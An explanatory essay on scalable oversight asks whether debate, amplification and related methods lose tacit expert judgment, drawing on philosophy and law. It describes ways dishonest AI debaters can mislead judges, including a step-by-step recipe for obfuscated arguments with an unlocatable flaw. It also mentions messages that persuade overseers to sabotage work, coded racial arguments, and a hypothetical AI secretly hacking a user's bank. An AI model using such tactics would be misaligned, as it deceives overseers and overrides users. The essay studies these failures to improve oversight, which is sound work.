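# Does oversight by explicit argument lose value that lives in tacit expert judgment?

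## Argument-based oversight and tacit judgment

Argument-based oversight means supervising an AI by judging the stated reasons for and against its output. AI safety researchers proposed it for work that a human supervisor cannot check unaided, such as a proof thousands of pages long or the design of a city's transit system. In debate, the best-known version, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner.

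Experts often rely on tacit judgments, which are verdicts they can reach reliably without being able to state adequate grounds for them. If a supervisor counts only what someone has argued, the supervisor may overlook the qualities behind these verdicts, and an AI trained to persuade the supervisor may stop producing work that has them. How much value would be lost this way is an open question.

### Work that people cannot check by looking

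Training a model requires some signal of how well it is doing, and that signal is much harder to get for some tasks than for others. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by this difficulty. For the easiest, a person can demonstrate the behaviour, as when labelling an image. For harder tasks, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour but people can recognise it, as with a robot doing a backflip. For still harder ones, a person can look at an answer and not know whether it is right, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some of these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A model could learn economic policy from how the economy later performed, but learning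 would be very slow because that feedback takes years to arrive.

Continuing with ordinary ratings is also risky, because raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will reward answers that merely sound true (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). This situation is already common. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that language models now give users arguments they could not have produced themselves, such as multistep derivations and audits of long schedules, and that users cannot tell from reading such an argument whether to accept it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that models rival the best humans where a program can verify the result but lag in "fuzzier" domains such as creative writing and the design of experiments.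 Tacit judgment probably matters most in those fuzzier domains.

### Preference comparison: a verdict with no reasons

The usual alternative to argument-based oversight is training on preference comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs and need not say why. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips that each lasted a second or two. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

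A neural network called a reward model then learned to predict the choices. It gives each clip a total score, R₁ or R₂, and the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is taken to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When two options have equal scores, the rater is predicted to choose either one with a 50% chance, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices, while the robot or game player learns to behave in ways that score highly. The procedure has no way to record a rater's reasons for a choice.

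Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can only "recognize" good behaviour. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning from human preferences*, the team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same trick. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes early work on text in which labelers also often just selected the best output, with no finer criteria. Such a choice is a holistic verdict, a judgment of a whole work given without scoring its parts or stating reasons.

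But a quick verdict can also be ignorant or prejudiced, and nothing in the data will show it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on human judges, contrasts the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" It suggests that the first question mostly elicits fast, heuristic thinking, while the second may elicit slower deliberation. It also grants that people may have correct intuitions about values without being able to specify the rules behind them. Debate's proponents therefore had the worry about tacit judgment almost from the start.

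### How a judgment becomes a set of reasons

Suppose a manager who is not a software architect must choose between two designs for a company's payment service. One design has a faster measured response time. A senior architect, who is responsible for the overall structure of the company's systems, prefers the slower one. When colleagues ask why, she can say only that the faster design will be painful to change.

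In a preference comparison, the slower design wins if the architect is the rater, and her choice is final. If the manager rates the designs instead, the architect's knowledge doesn't affect the result unless the manager happens to defer to her.

Irving and colleagues propose debate as a zero-sum game in which two debaters see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Training pushes each debater to win as often as it can. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

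"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither covers everything relevant to the choice. They follow one path through the tree of possible arguments, and if both are strong players, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree. The path ends at a leaf question, which the judge settles without further argument.

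Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They model the human judge as an efficient procedure H that accepts or rejects. A judge who checks a single answer x to a question q can handle problems of the form "there is an x such that H accepts (q, x)", the class known as NP. With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H accepts (q, x, y)". If the debaters alternate for more turns, perfect play covers PSPACE, every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. So a limited judge could in theory supervise far stronger debaters. But the theorem assumes that H is already available, and the same paper lists as a reason for worry that humans may be unable to "formalize their criteria for judgment".

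In the payment case, the debater for the faster design cites the measurements. The debater for the slower design says the faster one will be painful to change, and the opponent demands an example. If there is one, such as having to edit nine components instead of two to accept a second currency, the manager can check it. If the debater cannot find an example, the manager has to weigh the measurements against a general claim that the design will be painful to change.

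Debates between people follow these rules with some practical additions. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, debaters who had read a short story argued about it before a judge who had not. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotations. The judge gave a probability for each answer as the debate went on and received a small penalty for every extra round, which was a reason to stop when further argument no longer seemed worthwhile.

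In **consultancy**, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison condition for debate, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which the adviser knows more than the judge and may be arguing for something false. Elasky and colleagues use a milder form, in which the model defends its own answer. Zhang and colleagues remark that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's recommendation is in roughly the judge's position. A consultant arguing for the faster payment design has no reason to mention the cost of later changes, so it comes up only if the manager thinks to ask.

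**Amplification** means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones that separate overseers answer. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a person chooses the subquestions, copies of the AI model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model. For a choice between two transit systems, they suggest comparing usefulness and total cost and searching for risks, then dividing those tasks further into matters like capacity at bottlenecks and maintenance costs.

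The payment service would divide up in much the same way, and "how easy is it to change?" could be one of the subquestions, but somebody would still have to answer it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the person combining the answers must make value judgments, and that the trained model may end up treating the problem "holistically", since the subquestions serve only to produce training data. That leaves some room for unspoken judgment, but we can't tell how much from their experiments, which used five toy algorithmic tasks that a hand-coded program split up, with no human involved.

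In **written critique**, one model gives an answer, another critiques it, and the judge reads both. Elasky and colleagues recommend this shorter procedure for code and logic puzzles, where they found no measurable benefit from further rounds of rebuttal. A critic can point out a flaw that the judge would never have asked about, which a consultant will not do. But the critic must still find the flaw and describe it, and critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

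Rubric scoring grades an output against a written list of criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes labelers who score how far an output breaks a set of rules, and notes that for GPT-4 the model itself did some of this checking automatically. Rubric scoring differs from debate mainly in timing, since a debater finds reasons after seeing the work, while whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate them. A rubric for payment services might well include "easy to modify", but the scorer then needs some way to tell whether a design meets that criterion.

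### What experts know and cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, adds that medical students struggle for weeks before they can see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. In his account, a person attends *from* many small clues *to* the whole that they make up, without focusing on the clues themselves, some of which never reach consciousness.

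Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle to show that a correct rule can be little help in learning a skill. To correct a tilt, a rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt, but nobody learns to ride by memorising this. Polanyi also argued that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand and apply the words. If he is right, every form of argument-based oversight relies partly on tacit judgment, because even the manager reading a debate needs it to follow the sentences.

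The sociologist Harry Collins thought the term covered too many different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words with effort but have not, because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins found much of it in the 1970s among British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, where no scientist succeeded using written sources alone.

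*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. The person who has it cannot describe it, but scientists can in principle, and a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by following Polanyi's formula.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. It includes the rules of a language and the sense of how to cycle in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how imperfect a loaf can acceptably be. He holds that collective tacit knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some later genius may manage it. He also says that the three kinds of tacit knowledge mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has them.

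*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins slides from what a person knows to what a task involves. A robot that rides a bicycle by formula doesn't change what a human cyclist can explain. The objection seems right, and it matters for oversight because whether the architect can explain her remark is a separate question from whether anyone can. An AI debater might describe a structural weakness that she only senses, but it might equally give an accurate description that is as useless to the manager as the formula is to a child learning to ride.

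Her remark could contain all three kinds. She may be remembering an earlier system with the same layout, which nobody has asked her about. Years of reading designs may have trained her eye, as practice trains a radiologist's. And what counts as painful depends on what this company's engineers are used to and will tolerate. She could also be wrong. Failing to explain a verdict is not evidence that it rests on knowledge, which is why the definition of tacit judgment includes the word "reliably".

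### Omission, distortion and selection

A property is legible if it can be stated, pointed to and checked by someone without the expert's training. Response time is legible. "Painful to change" can be stated, but so far nobody has pointed to the part of the design that makes it so or given the manager a test. Effort can make a property more legible. For example, counting the components that a typical change would affect makes part of the architect's complaint legible. Argument-based oversight could lose what is still not legible in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

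*Omission* occurs when a quality is never stated and so plays no part in the decision. For example, the manager chooses on speed because the architect is on holiday, or because the debater on her side cannot turn her remark into an argument. Disagreement between experts' holistic verdicts and the outcome of a debate would not alone show omission, because the experts may be wrong. Stronger evidence would be a later, independent measure, such as the cost of modifying the service over three years, that the unexplained verdicts predicted and the stated arguments did not.

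*Distortion* occurs when stating reasons changes the judge's own verdict for the worse. When the architect has to justify her choice, she finds speed and cost easier to describe than structure, and talks herself into the faster design. Polanyi thought something like this happens in skilled performance, where a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. But Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, also held that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it if we then put it back together, so his theory does not settle which effect will be stronger. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning some judges to give reasons and others to give only a verdict, then comparing both groups with a trustworthy standard. The answer matters in practice because asking the architect more questions is the obvious remedy for omission but would make distortion worse.

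*Selection* occurs when a system optimised to win arguments moves toward what is easy to defend. It builds up over training and can happen even if no single decision is bad. If designs with good measurements keep winning, the model that drafts them will produce more such designs, and eventually the architect may never see one she likes. Christiano and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, user-reported satisfaction may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system learns to raise it by manipulating users.

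An experiment in which debaters argue over a fixed set of answers cannot detect selection, because the answers do not change. Detecting it would require a training run using debate, with some quality that nobody scored during training assessed before and after, and a second run using a different signal. The second run is needed because preference comparison also selects, favoring whatever impresses a rater in a few seconds. A decline under debate would therefore count against argument only if it were steeper than the decline in the run without debate.

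## The case that argument leaves out what cannot be said

Critics who worry about omission can put their case in four steps:

1. Some of what makes a work good is visible only to someone who takes in the whole work.
2. The person who sees it cannot state adequate grounds for the verdict.
3. A judge of arguments gives credit only for grounds that somebody states and the judge can check.
4. So the judge gives that part of the work's value no credit.

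This argument is incomplete, because an AI debater might be able to explain a verdict that the architect can't. To complete it, a critic has to make the much stronger claim that nobody in the debate can state grounds that the judge could check. AI researchers and philosophers have arrived at versions of that claim through different arguments.

### Splitting up a translation

One version of this case came from an exchange between Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on amplification and debate. They were discussing how finely amplification should split up a question.

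Christiano wanted the pieces to be small for safety. A clever enough message might persuade a human overseer to sabotage the work, and using ten copies of that overseer wouldn't help, because the same message would persuade them all. Short, common questions are less likely to contain such an attack. Christiano estimated that ten people could write and test about two million questions a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

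But the pieces become safer by losing context. One of Christiano's examples is the question of when some event happened. Someone might ask it to work out whether the event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu, and the overseer who gets the small question can't tell which. Christiano roughly calculates that if a question splits into 16 parts, each part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original, so someone who saw only that part would have, at best, about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question.

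That is a problem for any skill that depends on context, and Dai's example was translation. Someone who has read thousands of French sentences alongside their English versions has learned to translate, but may be able to use that knowledge only by translating a sentence. Take "Il ne manquait plus que ça." Word for word, it means roughly "It lacked no more than that," but a fluent speaker hears an exasperated "That's all we needed." If six overseers each see one word, none of them can use what they know about French sentences, even if all six are excellent translators. A dictionary of idioms would solve the problem for this sentence, but it wouldn't help with a joke whose tone depends on the previous page.

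Christiano accepted the point but proposed to keep splitting tasks, which he said means that "we will lose certain abilities". Translations would get worse, and after enough splitting the system might retain no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the system still reasoned well enough to learn from books and human translators, store what it learned, and work from that. He said it was an open question whether overseers who can each handle only the billion most common questions would together form a system that capable.

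Dai replied that splitting also damages the abilities the system would need to learn from anyone. It would have to understand what people mean, but someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. A system built from such overseers would take requests too literally without realising it. Splitting also damages helpfulness, which Dai described as forming a picture of the user, reading the request in that light, and balancing the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. People do much of this with knowledge and judgment they can't inspect in themselves. Consulting outside experts brings back the original difficulty, because long exchanges might corrupt the expert and short ones won't convey everything the expert knows.

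Their disagreement later proved to be partly a misunderstanding. Dai imagined a user who asks an AI to make money, and an AI that secretly hacks the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano regarded this as a lack of competence. He was mainly concerned with an AI that resists correction, and he hoped that a system that accepts correction would become more competent as it grew. Dai admitted misreading Christiano, who called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive. Neither had experimental evidence, so the question of recovery stayed open, but they agreed that splitting a task can waste knowledge that its overseers have.

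The translation example counts most against amplification. A debater can read the whole sentence and assess it with a translator's intuition, but must then show a judge who speaks no French why one version is better. How much the debater can convey depends on the kind of quality in question.

### Qualities that no description guarantees

For some qualities, stated grounds may never be enough to show that something has them, whoever states the grounds. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) argued this about words like "graceful", "delicate" and "balanced". He contrasted them with words like "lazy" and "intelligent". Nobody can completely define "intelligent", but if someone follows complicated instructions, masters evidence and solves hard problems, at some point it makes no sense to deny that they are intelligent.

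"Delicate" doesn't work like this, because a vase can be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled without being delicate. Almost the same features are associated with "insipid" and "anaemic". A colour that makes one painting delicate may spoil another. Sibley accepted that a description can rule out a quality. For example, a painting made up only of a few very pale bars cannot be garish. But he held that no description in non-aesthetic words can establish that a thing is delicate.

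He then imagined a man with no taste who works out rules for what other people call delicate. The man would often give the right answer. But if someone told him that an object was delicate when it wasn't, and made up an explanation, he couldn't detect the deception. If the word were "intelligent", he could often catch an inconsistency. This suggests that argument can mislead a judge as well as leave things out. If a debater praises a dull vase for its pale colours and curving lines, a judge without taste may credit it with a quality it doesn't have.

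Sibley's argument probably covers a good deal of creative writing and rather less of engineering. "Painful to change" seems closer to "lazy" than to "delicate". If ten ordinary changes to the payment service each mean editing nine components, nobody can sensibly deny that the service is painful to change. An architect's judgment that a design is "balanced" may be closer to Sibley's cases.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion about ethics. He argues that a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and can do so without being articulate enough to have the concept of kindness. Written rules can't replace this ability, because however subtle they are, cases will turn up where applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who wrote them, and not because that person has changed their mind.

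McDowell also doubts that a virtuous person decides by adding up reasons for and against. He thinks that when courage calls for facing a danger, the risk gives the courageous person no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason that others outweigh. If he is right, a judge who counts the risk as a point in favor of running away has already misunderstood the decision.

McDowell argues that a judgment nobody can reduce to a rule can be more than a feeling. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a person following the instruction "Add 2" gets every number right up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008. Nothing in the earlier answers ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and that they rely on the same kind of sense in hard ethical cases. This is a good answer to anyone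 who thinks that a judgment without a rule behind it can't be correct. However, it doesn't help us tell which judgments are correct, and people agree far more about adding 2 than about ethics.

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral thinking doesn't depend on having moral principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

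This view, called holism about reasons, is a bigger problem for rubrics than for debate, because people who write rubrics fix the value of a feature in advance, whereas someone in a debate can mention the drug.

The philosophical defense of moral principles also offers a partial defense of rubrics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain what makes an act right from principles that help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is little help in choosing shares, for which "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A practical principle can be useful even when applying it takes judgment. Similarly, "easy to modify" on a rubric may at least remind a skilled scorer to check for this.

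They can also argue that if people can tell right acts from wrong ones by looking at ordinary facts, they must have picked up some regularity that connects those facts to right and wrong. This seems plausible, but it doesn't help a judge of arguments much, because a brain or a neural network could contain a regularity that is far too complicated to state. Both sides generally agree that an enormous list matching every possible situation to a verdict wouldn't count as a moral principle, since it would explain nothing.

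Sibley, McDowell and Dancy themselves offer a better reply, since all three think that people can argue usefully about things they can't prove. Sibley lists seven methods that critics use to get others to see what they see. Critics point out flecks of colour or a dark mass, name the quality they have in mind, or link the two. They use metaphors and comparisons, such as asking how flat the picture would be if a certain patch were a lighter yellow and further to the right. They also repeat themselves in different words, and they gesture. McDowell says that a skilful description of a case can sometimes bring round a person who "simply" wasn't seeing it, and he counts such descriptions as arguments. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy writes that the natural method is to compare the disputed case with a simpler one that resembles it.

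A judge can therefore credit more than a debater has proved. Sometimes the argument directs the judge's attention to a quality, and the judge then sees it directly. This requires a judge who can examine the work and is sensitive enough to notice what the debater is pointing at. An editor choosing between two English versions of a poem can read both aloud, and a remark about the rhythm may be all the help she needs. The manager choosing a payment service could study the two diagrams all day without seeing the quality a debater pointed to. But debate's proponents designed it for judges who know much less than the debaters, and most such judges are in the manager's position.

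### What the judge can check

Irving and colleagues recognised some of these difficulties when they proposed debate. They point out that many judgments draw on several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. As a remedy, one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not work in general.

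Suppose the architect has noticed five independent signs that a design will be painful to change, each twice as likely to appear in a bad design as in a good one. If the odds were even beforehand, any one sign raises the probability of a bad design to 67%, and all five together raise it to 97%. An opponent who focuses on a single sign can truthfully call it weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if someone has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this needs testing.

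If the five signs were independent, a patient judge could combine them by multiplying the odds. But if the judgment is holistic, so that the importance of each sign depends on the other four, as the effect of a colour depends on the rest of the painting, no list of separate weights will give the right answer. An opponent who isolates one sign then removes the context that made it matter.

Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that unfamiliar concepts limit debate, although a judge can sometimes follow an argument without understanding its terms. In their example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of any of these can still work out that the free functor is unique. But people constantly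 reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and then the judge has no mechanical step to check. A debater who wants to use an unfamiliar *method* of reasoning must first convince the judge that it is sound, which Irving and colleagues think might be impossible.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Later tests with human debaters exposed a related problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates over physics questions, such as one about melting icebergs. The judges had passed a short test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, debaters exploited ambiguous wording by deciding later what they had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the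 ambiguous statement.

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. They describe how to make one. A debater who has to defend a false claim, F, picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater then defends each of them the same way, which produces four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false. The opponent may be certain that F is false, yet has to admit that any particular statement is about 99.9% likely to be true.

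The judge can't just trust an expert who says there is a mistake somewhere in a long argument, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. In both cases the opponent insists that the argument contains an error but can't find it, and the steps the judge checks nearly always hold up. If the judge accepted doubts that don't identify an error, liars could defeat any long argument they liked. This is a strong reason to count only what the judge can check, but under that rule an expert's well-founded doubt counts for no more than a bluff.

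Oversight by explicit argument could lose a lot of expert judgment. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more answers than they could defend to that same level of confidence with an argument a layperson could follow and verify. This claim is about expertise in general, and their debates weren't designed to test it.

Barnes gave an example of such confidence in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI alignment podcast. In a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because she has a sense that arguments from energy are usually simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The debater can tell the judge about this suspicion, but a judge who hasn't worked through the same problems can't know whether to rely on it.

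An AI model's equivalent of those problems is its training data. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. In principle, it could defend the rule by reporting how well it worked on each half of the data, and the opponent could challenge either figure. But as Barnes explained to Filan, an efficient model won't have stored how the rule did on each example, so neither debater could complete the argument. She thinks debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning. If tacit judgment is mostly knowledge of that kind, as the translation example suggests, this is the critics' best technical support.

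The experimental evidence is much weaker. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can reliably produce obfuscated arguments. The researchers constructed several, examined them and concluded that a practised debater could get good at making them, but they didn't systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws. The tactic's value was also less clear in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had plenty of easier tricks. These examples make the problem credible but don't show how often it would change a verdict. Researchers have since proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to address the problem.

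Barnes also suggested that people may be unable to explain their reasoning partly because they have rarely needed to keep it, and so discard it after use. Debate rewards a model for explaining its reasoning convincingly, so a model trained this way might keep its reasoning in a form it can report. In that case, the architect's inability to explain her judgment would be weak evidence about whether an AI debater could explain it for her, although the judge would still need some way to check the explanation.

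If some knowledge is still inaccessible to debate, a model trained by debate will be weaker than one trained without it. Irving and colleagues accept that this could happen, but suggest that the weaker model may still be preferable, because a model whose answers nobody can explain may be too untrustworthy to use.

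## The case that little of worth is lost

A defender of argument-based oversight can agree that experts know things they can't put into words, and still expect to lose little by ignoring that knowledge. Experts' unexplained verdicts reflect mistakes as well as knowledge, and a supervisor who can't see the grounds for a verdict has trouble telling whether it is sound. The defender's case requires only that judges who weigh arguments do better overall than judges who trust unexplained verdicts.

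### What people would say on reflection

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell give several reasons to distrust a person's direct answer about which option is better. The person may be biased towards their own group. They may not know enough. For example, deciding whether an injury was malpractice can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. The question may need more thought than anyone can give it. The answer may also depend on a community's customs, such as how much money a person should return to someone who entrusted them with it.

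Irving and Askell believe that a right answer still exists in these cases. Alignment could mean acting on the answer the person would give if they had help avoiding their biases, access to all the knowledge in the world, and as long as they liked to think. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium. Philosophers usually use the term for the point at which someone has revised their general principles and their judgments about particular cases in light of each other until the two no longer conflict.

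By this standard, the architect's dislike of the faster payment service has value only if it would survive reflection. If she dislikes the design because it looks like a rival team's, reflection would remove the dislike, and a debate would lose nothing by ignoring it. If she has noticed a real weakness, she could presumably work out what it is, given unlimited time and knowledge. Debate is meant to approximate this process by having the AIs supply the knowledge and corrections that a person lacks.

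The step from reflection to argument is weak, because the definition of reflective equilibrium doesn't require that people who have reflected be able to explain the result. A critic who spent a thousand years looking at vases might develop a far better eye and still be unable to prove that one vase is delicate and another insipid. If Sibley is right about such words, we should expect this. So someone can accept reflective equilibrium as the goal and still think that an expert's practised verdict comes closer to it than a debate in front of a novice. Irving and Askell themselves doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

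Irving and Askell also doubt that debate will improve every judge. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody points out the bias should do better with debate, and so should a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But if a judge readily accepts statements that reinforce a prejudice, a debater trained to win will learn to supply them. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. Irving and Askell call this threshold model "only intuition". They don't know which side of the threshold most people are on, and they say that it could vary widely from one question to another. Such variation matters for tacit judgment, because the manager might judge costs well and software structure badly within the same debate.

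Irving and Askell use a hiring experiment to show how argument might help. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly gave them white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to a decision like this. An argument against a candidate because of their name would look obviously racist, and at least some judges would then refuse to discriminate. This seems plausible for crude prejudice, but a debater could instead say that the candidate wouldn't fit in with the team. Irving and Askell also warn that an AI might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing.

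### Verdicts that nobody can check

The employers in that experiment didn't have to explain themselves, and neither does an architect whose word is final. She might call a design "painful to change" because she has never used the newer technology, or because the slower design came from a colleague she admires. If she gives no reasons, the manager can't tell when prejudice, habit or status is behind her verdict.

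Many courts expect judges to justify important rulings in writing. According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, people expect this to constrain judges because writing makes them deliberate and published reasons make them accountable. American judges say "it won't write" about a result that seemed right until they tried to justify it in an opinion (Oldfather, 2008, *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*). Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, described reading the briefs, studying the record, deciding how to rule, and then finding that he couldn't write an acceptable opinion that reached that result. Richard Posner, another appeals judge, thought that writing gives people some critical distance from reasoning that had seemed sound to them.

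Reasons also let people compare one decision with the next. Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason nearly always covers more cases than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he'll carry one whenever rain is forecast. Likewise, a court that gives a reason commits itself to following that reason in later cases unless it can distinguish them.

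Schauer's example of a court failing to apply its stated reason consistently is *Shelley v. Kraemer*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against property deeds that barred buyers by race. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee restricts only the state, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when state courts enforce it. The Court was later unwilling to apply this reasoning to every will, contract or trespass case that involved racial discrimination. Anyone could see the inconsistency, because the Court had stated its reason.

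The manager could test the architect in the same way. If she objects to the faster design because it spreads the payment rules over nine components, he can see whether she raises the same objection next month to a design she likes that spreads them over ten. If she doesn't, something else probably led to her first verdict.

But people can check unexplained verdicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan detected prejudice across thousands of them without asking any employer for a reason. The manager could record which designs the architect called painful to change, then compare that record with what later changes cost. This takes many cases and sometimes years, whereas he can start checking a reason immediately. That gives argument an advantage for a single urgent decision about an unfamiliar kind of work.

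A more serious objection is that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Schauer describes the view of the Legal Realists, mainly twentieth-century American legal thinkers, that judges often settle on a preferred outcome almost intuitively and holistically, then look for law to support it. A milder claim, which he treats as close to conventional wisdom, is that judges' opinions make decisions involving choice look as though earlier cases compelled them. A prejudiced judge who writes well can therefore hide the prejudice behind respectable reasons. Even an honest reason can leave the crucial judgment unexplained. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* imagines a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because a famous case from 1803 "so dictates". The judge may sincerely believe this, but readers who doubt that the case applies don't learn why the judge thinks it does.

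The requirement may still be useful as a filter, since it blocks results that a judge can't acceptably justify. How much value this loses depends on how often those results were correct. Judges who say that an opinion "won't write" normally assume that the result was wrong, but it may sometimes have been right even though they couldn't justify it. Oldfather concludes from psychological research that writing usually improves a decision or makes no difference, but that it could make some decisions worse, mainly those that depend on complicated facts and on judgments of context that are hard to articulate. He also warns that the experiments took place in settings very different from a courtroom.

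Courts demand reasons selectively. In its 2006 term the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions after hearing argument. It normally rejects the rest without explanation. Trial judges rule on objections with a single word. Courts do much of this to save time, but the law typically forbids juries to give reasons even when they have time. A jury hears two sides argue and then returns a verdict without reasons, much as the judge in an AI debate can. So legal practice gives good support for requiring advocates to state their case, but less for ignoring any judgment that comes without reasons.

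### Making arguments and judging them

The architect's trouble explaining herself would matter less if AIs produced the arguments and people only had to assess them. Some psychologists think this division of labour suits people well. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to decide whether to be persuaded. Speakers need arguments to convince listeners who don't already trust them, and listeners need to assess those arguments to avoid being misled.

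If that is right, people should be one-sided and lazy when they produce arguments, and more careful when they assess other people's. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing a flat. Martin says the one in Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Waiting for Sarah's objection and answering it takes him less effort than trying to anticipate everything she might say.

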